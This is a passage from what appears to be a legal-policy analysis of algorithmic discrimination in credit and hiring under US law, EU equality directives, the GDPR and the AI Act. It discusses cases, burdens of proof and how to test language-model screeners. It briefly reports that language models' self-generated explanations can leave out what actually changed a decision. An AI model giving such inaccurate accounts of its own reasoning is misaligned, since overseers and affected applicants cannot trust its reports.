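Black and colleagues want courts to require lenders and employers to show, as part of their defence, that they made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. A practice is hardly "necessary", they argue, if the company could have found an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. Developers already try many versions to improve accuracy, and could record each version's disparities at little extra cost. A claimant usually lacks the data and expertise to do this search. Several federal appeals courts in the early 1970s did require employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed.

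The main legal objection is that Title VII now requires the claimant to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. HUD also put that burden on claimants in its 2013 housing rule, to avoid making either side prove a negative. Black and colleagues reply that they would require only reasonable effort from a company, depending on its resources, common practice in its industry and the size of the gap. They hoped the EEOC, the CFPB and HUD would adopt the idea. None of the three is likely to now, but a court still could.

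*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that financial institutions have a minimum level of fairness testing that is largely absent in other fields, though their methods vary. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the search for fairer alternatives as a key part of complying with laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the government's current reading of that Act, lenders have much less reason to search for them.

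Laufer and colleagues show why courts should also be careful with alternatives that claimants find afterwards. Someone who knows which past borrowers repaid can write a rule that approves exactly those borrowers, along with an equal share of each group among recent applicants. The rule would look perfect on both sets of data but be useless for the next applicant. They therefore propose that a court compare how the lender's model and the claimant's alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future. A very complex alternative would need more support than a small variation on the lender's own model.

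They also argue against penalising companies for every fairer model they rejected. In one of their searches through 100 models, the model that looked fairest was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time. A lender that searches carefully will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer. Black and colleagues would let claimants use a rejected model as evidence. That seems reasonable if the lender's own tests at the time showed that the model was fairer and equally accurate, but not if its advantage appeared only later.

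### Prompts as alternatives

A lender that uses a language model can create an alternative by rewriting the prompt. It might test 20 prompts on the same past applications in a day, so a lender that never looked for an alternative would find it hard to argue that the search was too burdensome.

However, the prompt with the best result may not be the fairest, because a language model may approve an application on one run and reject it on the next. Suppose all 20 prompts have a long-run impact ratio of 0.80, but chance typically moves each measured ratio up or down by 0.03. The best of the 20 will then probably measure about 0.86, even though it is no fairer than the rest. The lender should therefore run each application several times and confirm the winning prompt on applications it did not use in the search.

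The claimant's expert can make the same mistake, or exploit it. A prompt that tells the model to ignore an applicant's college will probably work similarly on new applicants, but one that lists 60 employers whose staff should receive loans may fit only the applicants in the old files.

The lender must also check accuracy, which takes longer. It knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have, so a prompt that approves different people may be better or worse than the old files suggest. This problem remains if the lender uses the language model only to extract facts and makes the decision with a scorecard, but it can then at least apply the method of Gillis and colleagues to the scorecard.

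A prompt that narrowed the gap in March may no longer do so after the developer updates the model in June, so the lender should keep using a fixed version between tests if the developer offers one. By the time a lawsuit begins, the developer may have withdrawn the version used to reject the claimant, and neither side could then rerun her application on it.

### Who can search when a vendor controls the model

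Several banks shared Upstart's model but used different prices and approval criteria. A bank could change its own criteria, but Upstart was in the best position to retrain the model. Black and colleagues note that even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed almost two years to find alternatives, partly because it had to protect confidential data. A claimant facing an uncooperative vendor would probably take longer, and the vendor could update the model in the meantime.

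When a lender uses a general-purpose language model, neither the lender nor the model's developer can run the whole search for a fairer model alone. The developer can retrain the model or adjust its internal workings, but it usually does not have the lender's applications or repayment records. The lender has those records but can change only the prompt, the inputs, the cutoff and its choice of model. It should try those changes first, since they need no one's permission. It could also negotiate a contract that gives it advance notice of updates and time to test them.

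Relman Colfax recommended that regulators review testing by outside developers as well as by lenders. A state can get similar access through a settlement, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. Earnest must give the state's attorney general raw data about Massachusetts consumers on request, and must keep each applicant's inputs, predictions and loan outcome. With those records, the state could look for a fairer model itself.

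## Hiring algorithms under EU equality law

Black and colleagues want US courts to make companies show that they searched for a fairer model. EU employers already carry much of that burden, because an employer defending a practice with unequal effects must prove that it was necessary. The main rules on hiring are in three directives, which are EU laws that each member state implements through its own statutes. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and Directive 2006/54 covers sex. National courts decide the cases and can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret a directive.

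The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a language model that screens applicants. The closest decisions come from national bodies. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a delivery company's ranking of its riders, and in 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies ruled against the way Facebook distributes job adverts.

### Particular disadvantage and justification

The three directives define indirect discrimination in nearly the same words. The claimant points to an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put people with a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage". The practice is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Means are appropriate if they serve the aim, and necessary if nothing less harmful would serve it equally well.

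The directives contain no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that let workers complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The test then in force required that a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men meet the condition. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this gap did not appear large enough on its face, but said a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case under Directive 2000/43, the Court held that a particular disadvantage must fall particularly on people of one ethnic origin but need not be especially serious.

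The words "would put" also allow a claim before anyone has counted the people harmed, and the Bologna case shows how broadly a court may interpret them.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Deliveroo's Italian riders booked their shifts through an app. An algorithm nicknamed Frank scored each rider for reliability and participation, and riders with the highest scores chose their shifts first, according to Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*. Riders' reliability scores fell if they failed to cancel a booked shift at least 24 hours before it began, according to Geiger's *Court Rules Deliveroo Used 'Discriminatory' Algorithm* (2021). Three trade unions took the company to court in December 2019.

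Neither score included union activity. The unions complained that the algorithm treated all late absences alike. If two riders with perfect records each miss a Friday shift, one because she overslept and the other because she joined a strike, both lose the same number of points and get a worse choice of later shifts. A rider who strikes repeatedly will end up with the shifts nobody else wants. The news service Mind (2021) reported that the court called the system "blind" for ignoring the reasons for absence.

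Italian courts treat union activity as a form of belief, which brings it under the national law that implements Directive 2000/78. In *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*, Purificato agrees that anti-discrimination law applies to union activity. The Bologna court found indirect discrimination. It noted that Deliveroo already made a few exceptions, such as when the app malfunctioned, so the company could consider reasons when it chose to. Deliveroo had also not shown the court exactly how the algorithm worked. The judge ordered the company to change the algorithm, publicise the decision and pay the unions €50,000, according to IOE's *Bologna Labour Court held a previously used algorithm of a platform company*. Deliveroo had stopped using the system by then.

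Deliveroo's Italian manager objected that the ruling rested on "a hypothetical and potential evaluation without concrete evidence", the news site DP Tribune reported. The unions had not shown how many strikers lost shifts, but EU law does not always require a victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice found that a Belgian door company had discriminated when a director said publicly that it would not hire "immigrants", although no rejected applicant had come forward. The Bologna court's failure to measure the disadvantage is a better objection, because a rider who knew about a strike two days ahead could cancel in time and keep her reliability score.

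*Frank, Deliveroo's conscious algorithm* (Fernández Sánchez, 2021) describes the Deliveroo ruling as the first in Europe to declare that a system of algorithmic management may discriminate against workers who are sick or involved in union action. The ruling most helps claimants who know what rule the system applies. If an employer's prompt tells a language model to prefer continuous employment, an applicant who obtains the prompt can argue, as the unions did, that the rule ignores whether a gap came from idleness, illness or childbirth. If the prompt only asks for the best 20 candidates, the applicant has no rule to criticise and needs evidence of outcomes.

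### Meta's delivery of job adverts

Global Witness, an international non-profit, gathered that kind of evidence about Facebook, which Meta owns. It paid to advertise real vacancies and let Facebook's algorithm choose who saw them. A lawyer for one of the complainants said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the vacancies came from the jobs site Indeed and that the ads used gender-neutral pictures and wording. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, Facebook showed receptionist jobs to women 97% of the time and mechanic jobs to men 96% of the time.

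These are shares of the people who saw each advert, so they are not selection rates. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanic advert, the impact ratio for women was 4 ÷ 96, or about 0.04. If men had made up 60% of the potential audience, the ratio would still have been 0.06.

Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights group, Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025. It held that the tests created a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta had to refute but did not. Meta admitted that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from what users click, so past stereotypes can shape later adverts. If mostly men have clicked on adverts for mechanic jobs,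 women see fewer of them and get fewer chances to click.

Prakken d'Oliveira reports that the Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor the algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it found. This goes further than Title VII, which gives employers no separate duty to test. The complainants also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not find any.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's job ads algorithm indirectly discriminated based on sex, and it gave Meta three months to act, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the decision.

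Neither decision has the force of a court judgment. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch ruling is not binding, though a court that later hears the dispute would have to consider it. Both decisions also concern adverts, which an outsider can test by opening an advertising account. To test an employer's screening model in the same way, a campaign group would have to send it hundreds of fictitious applications.

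Meta already barred advertisers from targeting job adverts by gender, but this did not prevent findings against Meta in either country. The ban resembles surface alignment because it stopped advertisers from requesting a skewed audience, while the algorithm still produced one.

### When a proxy makes the discrimination direct

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably "on grounds of" a protected characteristic. An employer cannot justify it apart from narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job. For age, however, Directive 2000/78 lets member states permit direct distinctions that serve a legitimate aim. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that direct discrimination requires no intent, so it covers more cases than disparate treatment.

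Using a proxy for a protected characteristic can count as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch employer turned down a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the employer's motive was financial, because only women can be refused a job on account of pregnancy. In later cases, the Court has asked whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic.

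*CHEZ* offers a second route. The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ placed its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read easily, and about 1.7 metres up elsewhere. It said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. Some evidence supported that finding. The company had used high meters only in Roma districts, blamed Roma for most of the tampering, and offered no proof of the damage because it considered the damage common knowledge.

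The Court was stricter about what counts as a proxy for ethnic origin in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish lender asked a car loan applicant born in Bosnia for extra identification because of the birthplace on his driving licence, but did not ask his Danish-born partner. The Court held that country of birth is only one of several factors that make up ethnic origin. It found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination, because the lender's rule applied to everyone born outside a group of mostly EU countries and did not single out a particular ethnic group.

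| If a model marks an applicant down for | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Maternity leave | Direct sex discrimination, as in *Dekker* |
| Being old enough for a state pension | Direct age discrimination, which may be justifiable |
| Birth outside the EU | Neither on its own, after *Jyske Finans* |
| A gap in employment | Indirect sex discrimination, if it affects women more |
| Urban slang in the cover letter | Probably indirect ethnic discrimination, if it affects one group more |

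*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, 2024) proposes a two-part test for direct discrimination by proxy, and a claim needs both parts. "Proxy capacity" means that an input is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, and "proxy use" means that the algorithm treats people differently because of that input. With a language model, use is easier to test. An expert can delete a mention of maternity leave from a résumé, run the model again and compare the scores. Capacity is harder to test because a model may infer an applicant's origin from a name, a school and a turn of phrase together when none of them is conclusive alone. The Dutch experiments with Straattaal show that models make such associations, but many people who use that slang have no migrant background.

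Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, and that some of it is direct even when unintended. If courts accept this, a name-swap test would be much more powerful evidence in the EU than in the United States. If a model scores the same résumé lower under a Turkish name than under a German one without the employer's knowledge, the applicant would struggle to prove disparate treatment under Title VII. In the EU, her lawyer could argue that the name served only as a marker of ethnic origin and that the law does not let the employer justify the difference. The employer would cite *Jyske Finans* and reply that names, like birthplaces, do not correspond exactly to ethnic groups. That reply seems weaker for names, since a name has no bearing on the work and nothing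 else in the résumé has changed.

The Meta decisions leave this point open. Both bodies called the discrimination indirect, although an algorithm that uses gender as an input could be directly discriminatory, and the Défenseur des droits wrote that the system treats users differently "because of their gender". According to MediaLaws, the Dutch complainants had also framed the discrimination as indirect. That claim was probably easier to prove, because the skewed audiences were enough, whereas a direct claim would have required evidence that the gender input changed who saw the adverts.

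### From suspicion to presumption

The directives divide the burden of proof into two steps. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume that discrimination has occurred. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. It can do this by showing that there was no disadvantage, that something unrelated to the protected characteristic caused the disadvantage or, if the discrimination was indirect, that the practice was justified. The employer loses if it offers only a denial or if its evidence leaves the court undecided.

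A claimant's initial burden is lighter under EU law than under Title VII, which requires the claimant to persuade the court that a particular practice causes the gap. An EU claimant must prove only facts that support a presumption of discrimination. National law decides what counts as evidence, which may include statistics. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court of Justice held that claimants need not produce specific statistics on the affected workers if these are unavailable to them or difficult to get.

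Opacity can count against the employer. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility, training and seniority. Workers knew what they were paid but not how the company had calculated it. Figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise, women could never identify the criterion responsible. The Court expected the rule to force employers to explain how they had applied each criterion.

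The Court also found that if supplements for the quality of work systematically went to men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work would generally be worse. A claimant could make a similar argument about a model that consistently gives women lower scores for "overall quality".

EU law is weaker on access to the employer's files. Patrick Kelly, a qualified teacher, applied for a social work course at University College Dublin and was convinced that the university had accepted less qualified women. He asked for the other candidates' applications and scores. In *Kelly* (2011), the Court held that the directive then in force gave him no right to them, but that national courts must make sure a refusal does not undermine the directive's purpose.

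Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer in her forties, applied to a German company for a job that matched her qualifications. The company rejected her, advertised the job again and rejected her a second time, without giving her an interview or a reason. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired. But a court deciding whether to presume discrimination could consider the company's refusal to disclose any information, the match between her skills and the advert, and the two rejections without an interview.

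### When nobody can state the reasons

An employer that uses a language model may be unable to say why the model gave one applicant a 6 and another an 8, whereas Danfoss's managers knew why they had awarded each pay supplement. The employer could argue that it is hiding nothing and that a court should not punish it for ignorance it shares with the applicant.

That argument fits poorly with *Danfoss*, where the Court was concerned with what the workers could find out. The employer chose the system and can run tests that an applicant cannot. To discharge its burden of proof, it would need outcome figures or controlled reruns. The model's own explanations would not be enough, because they can leave out what changed the decision, as Karvonen and Marks found.

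However, opacity alone does not shift the burden of proof. The Danish workers had shown a measured pay gap as well as an opaque system, and *Meister* treats an employer's refusal to disclose information as only one factor among several. A rejected applicant who knows only that a model read her résumé has no measured gap to present. *Danfoss* also concerned the pay of existing employees, who can compare payslips, while applicants rarely know one another. A court could extend the ruling to recruitment, since the later directives use the same two steps for both pay and recruitment, but the Court of Justice has not said how the ruling would apply to a scoring model.

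In *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Hacker argued that victims of algorithmic discrimination will rarely obtain the data they need and that employers can too easily justify a model by its accuracy. He wanted regulators to use their data protection powers to inspect these models. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) also lists the opacity of algorithms among the law's weaknesses, along with the lack of a clear rule for when indirect discrimination exists. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that the law is only partly harmonised across the EU, so evidence that succeeds in one country may fail in another.

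In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that European judges had relied more on intuition than on consistent statistics. They saw some value in this flexibility, but thought it would serve victims badly when an algorithm disadvantages people in ways nobody would guess. They proposed that courts start from a common measure, conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

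In the earlier example of employment gaps, 1,000 people applied from each of two groups, and a model that rewarded unbroken employment advanced 280 from group A and 205 from group B.

| Applicants | Group B's share of those rejected | Group B's share of those who advance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.5% | 42.3% |
| Unbroken employment record | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Gap in employment | 61.9% | 61.9% |

Overall, group B is over-represented among the rejected by about ten percentage points, but the disparity disappears among people with similar employment records. The employer will want the court to use this conditional comparison, and the claimant will want the overall one. The choice depends on whether employment gaps are a legitimate reason to reject someone, which the employer is supposed to prove at the justification stage. If the court accepted the conditional comparison before then, the employer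 could skip that proof. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) examines how both measures fit the law.

Hacker's worry about access seems better founded than his worry about accuracy. Even an accurate model has to be necessary, and a court that takes that requirement seriously will ask whether a different prompt would have worked as well.

### One employer under two laws

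The employer in the earlier examples uses a language model that refuses openly biased requests. The model produces an impact ratio of 0.73 among 2,000 applicants, and the employer has never checked the outcomes.

| Step | EU law | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| First showing | Facts from which a court may presume discrimination | Proof that a particular practice causes the gap |
| Scores nobody can explain | Can help shift the burden if there is also a gap | The court may treat the process as one practice if its elements are inseparable |
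| Justification | The employer proves a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means | The employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Part of the employer's proof of necessity | The claimant must show one |
| The model's refusals | Little help against either kind of claim | Some help against disparate treatment, none against disparate impact |

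The figures would probably create a presumption of discrimination under EU law, but a claimant may never see them, and for ethnic origin they may not exist. Unlike US employers, many European employers do not record applicants' ethnic origin, and France restricts such data. Claims based on sex or age are therefore more practical, since a résumé usually reveals both. EU data protection law and the AI Act may give applicants other ways to obtain information.

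If the burden of proof shifts, the employer must justify the ranking. Its aim of finding good candidates quickly is clearly legitimate. But to show that the ranking is appropriate, it needs evidence that the scores identify people who can do the job, and it has none. Necessity is even harder to show. A US claimant would have to find a prompt that narrows the gap and works as well, but in the EU the employer must show that no such prompt was reasonably available, which it can hardly do if it tried only one. If the shortlist went to a recruiter, the employer might argue that the recruiter's choices caused the gap, but it would have to prove that too.

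The vendor's role matters less under EU law than it did in *Mobley*. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) notes that an organisation that uses a tool developed by someone else remains responsible to the victim, though it could try to sue the developer afterwards. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has told Dutch employers the same about recruitment software.

In the EU, neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires proof of intent, so the model's refusals matter less as evidence than in a US disparate treatment case. They might still prevent conduct like that alleged in Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026). Former employees accuse a start-up in Alsace of using AI to build recruitment software that excluded women, older people and applicants of African origin, which the company denies. A model that refused to help write such filters would have spared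 an employer a case of direct discrimination, but the employer with the ratio of 0.73 never asked for such a filter.

An EU employer that discovers the gap may have more freedom to correct it than *Ricci* allows in the United States. In 2023 the Dutch Institute considered Breeze, a dating app whose algorithm was likely to match users with dark skin or a migrant background less often. It concluded that Breeze could adjust the algorithm to prevent this without discriminating against other users. EU law limits this freedom in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women wherever women held fewer than half the posts. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference that left room for the circumstances of individual male candidates. Under these rulings, an employer should be safe revising a prompt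 for all applicants but would not be safe giving one group an automatic bonus.

An individual applicant's claim is often worth little. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court let Germany cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, if the employer proves this. Few applicants will pay a statistical expert to pursue such a sum. Unions and campaign groups brought the Deliveroo and Meta cases. They had the money to investigate and did not need to find a rejected applicant first.

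## Credit scoring in the EU and the duties of the AI Act

In July 2015 a man in Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. He was in his thirties, spoke Finnish, lived in a thinly populated rural area and had no record of missed payments. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give a reason, then said it had relied on a score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

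The service gave applicants points according to how common bad credit records were among people like them. Men default more often than women in Finland, so men received fewer points. Finnish speakers received fewer points than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also affected the score. Svea Ekonomi never asked for the man's income. A woman or a Swedish-speaking man with the same file would have got the credit.

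In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if it continued. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal classed it as direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The company had cited economic reasons, and its country manager said that no outside body should define its credit criteria. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

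The tribunal objected that the company had judged the man by other people's debts. It did not need to find the statistics on men or Finnish speakers wrong. AlgorithmWatch concludes that statistics must not count for more than individual factors. This is hard to apply literally, because even a person's own payment history predicts default only by comparison with people who had similar histories. A more workable rule would separate what an applicant has done from what similar people have done. Earnest's use of college default rates, which Massachusetts challenged, had the same fault as the points given for place of residence in the Finnish case.

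### Which characteristics EU law protects in lending

EU equality law covers fewer characteristics in lending than in hiring. Directive 2000/43 prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in both jobs and goods and services, and Directive 2004/113 prohibits sex discrimination in goods and services. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. The Finnish applicant's complaints about age, language and residence therefore depended on national law.

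Lithuania's equality ombudsman dealt with a complaint from a 76-year-old whose lender would not refinance loans for anyone over 75 (*Dėl galimos diskriminacijos amžiaus pagrindu atsisakant refinansuoti paskolą tyrimo*, 2025). At the time, no EU equality directive prohibited such a limit.

For sex, the leading decision is *Test-Achats* (2011). Directive 2004/113 let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down that exception with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ruling concerned insurance, but lenders never had such an exception.

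A scoring company in Estonia made a similar defence of its conventional statistical model, which gave women higher scores. The company argued that including sex was statistically justified and reduced errors, and that the banks, not the company, made the lending decisions. Estonia's equality commissioner rejected both arguments in *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026). The law prohibits distinguishing by sex when assessing creditworthiness, and the score affected people's access to loans regardless of who made the final decision.

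This rule can disadvantage the group with the lower default rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have otherwise identical files, and 8% of the men and 5% of the women would default. A lender that accepts a risk of up to 6% would approve all the women if it could consider sex. Otherwise, it predicts a risk of 6.5% for everyone and approves nobody. The lender may then look for other inputs that predict default, some of which will correlate with sex. The European Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats* allow insurers to use such inputs if they are real risk factors in their own right, and give engine size in car insurance as an example.

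The second Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers far more characteristics. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) prohibits credit conditions that discriminate against people legally resident in the EU because of their nationality, place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include language, disability and age.

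| Characteristic | Hiring | Lending, under the equality directives | Consumer credit, under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age, disability, religion, sexual orientation | Yes | National law only | Yes |
| Language | National law only | National law only | Yes |

Article 6 also lets lenders offer different conditions of access if they are "duly justified by objective criteria". The Estonian commissioner reads the article as an outright ban on discriminating by demographic characteristics. That reading seems too strong, because a lender could probably still defend a shorter loan for an 80-year-old. The lender could not use the clause to justify including sex in a score, because Directive 2004/113 still applies.

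The new directive covers loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later products, according to the European Parliament's summary, but mortgages have their own directive. The new directive binds member states and not lenders directly, so an applicant has to sue under the national law that implements it.

Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) requires lenders to assess thoroughly, in the applicant's interest, whether each applicant can repay. They must base the assessment on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use data on ethnic origin, religion or health, or information from social networks. Svea Ekonomi's practice of scoring a man without asking what he earned would fail this test even without any discrimination. A lender would also fail it by giving a language model only a name, an age and an address and asking for a risk rating.

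### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both hiring and lending. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lenders and employers could argue that Article 22 did not cover their decisions because a person made the final one.

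A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the inputs and their weights a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice limited that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

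The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

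This makes a brief human review much less useful for avoiding Article 22. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the ruling, points out that a bank employee made the final decision in that case. If a recruiter opens only the best-ranked applications, the other applicants can argue that the decision about them was automated. An employer can answer this argument well if its recruiters often overrule the model and it has kept a record. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Court left it to the German court to establish how much the score had counted.

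The ruling still allows scoring, because the GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The applicant must normally be able to reach a human reviewer and contest the result. The Court added that a national law authorising such decisions must require measures to prevent discriminatory effects. Except under narrow conditions, automated decisions may not use data about ethnic origin, religion, health or trade union membership. A résumé that mentions a church, an illness or a union post contains such data.

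### What explanation an applicant can demand

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the applicant can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. A court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law.

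According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

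An explanation of this kind could have been almost enough to win the Finnish case, because a statement that the man would have passed the credit scoring if he had been a woman is proof of direct discrimination. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* records that Finland's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic to him.

The Court's test is hard to apply to language models. The lender can disclose its prompt and the data it supplied, but these don't show how the data affected the model's output. The reasons the model generates don't reliably describe the procedure "actually applied" either. Rerunning the application with one fact changed would give a better indication of that procedure. But the lender will probably vary the income and not the name, and the ruling does not clearly require it to test both.

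If a person really made the decision, the applicant still has the ordinary right to a copy of her data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the applicant can probably obtain the model's score and its written assessment of her.

None of these rights gives her other applicants' results, so she cannot calculate a selection rate. A trade union or campaign group could ask several hundred rejected applicants to request their scores, and then pool the results. A court might doubt that these volunteers were typical, but their scores could be enough to suggest a pattern.

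The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers more protection than the GDPR. Whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can demand a clear explanation, give her own view and ask for a review, even if a person makes the decision. She does not first have to prove that the lender relied heavily on the score. The lender must tell a rejected applicant about these rights.

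### The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit

Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules for AI where most governments had issued ethics guidelines. The resulting AI Act sorts systems by risk. Its high-risk list includes systems for recruiting and selecting people, such as tools that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates, and systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. A tool that performs only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people, which includes scoring applicants.

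The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name, has the heaviest duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that these duties also apply to providers based outside the EU. A provider must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. If the provider does not train a model, these rules apply only to its testing data. A company that only writes a prompt for someone else's model could argue that it does not train one.

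The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so a provider that measures an impact ratio of 0.73 must judge for itself whether it has done enough. But the duty covers every characteristic that EU law protects in the relevant field, including age and disability, which New York City's audit leaves out.

Surface alignment does not satisfy this duty. The 2026 amendments to the Act recognise "refusal training" as a safeguard, but in their ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent. Developers can train a model to refuse such an image because it is recognisable on its own, unlike a skewed ranking.

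To compare a model's results by ethnic origin, religion or disability, a company needs data that the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act to allow this processing where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, restrict access, record its reasons and delete the data afterwards. Previously only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. It now also covers the employers and lenders that use the systems, known as deployers, but does not require them to test anything. They don't need this permission to compare results by sex or age, which the GDPR does not classify as sensitive.

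Article 4a has two practical weaknesses. Many European employers lack data on ethnic origin, and the article does not provide it. It also forbids companies to give "other parties" access to the sensitive data, which, read literally, would make it hard to share the data with an outside auditor.

Providers and deployers share the duty of human oversight. The provider must design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it. The deployer must assign reviewers who have the competence, training and authority to do so. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that the power to override the system offers little protection unless someone checks how often reviewers use it.

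Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. A lender must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, describing who could be harmed, how, and what the lender will do if that happens. The lender must then send the result to the authorities. Private employers generally don't have to make this assessment, although the Act treats hiring as equally risky.

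Article 86 gives a person adversely affected by a high-risk system's output the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, it doesn't require the person to show that the decision was automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should matter more to job applicants than to consumer borrowers.

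### Providers that check themselves

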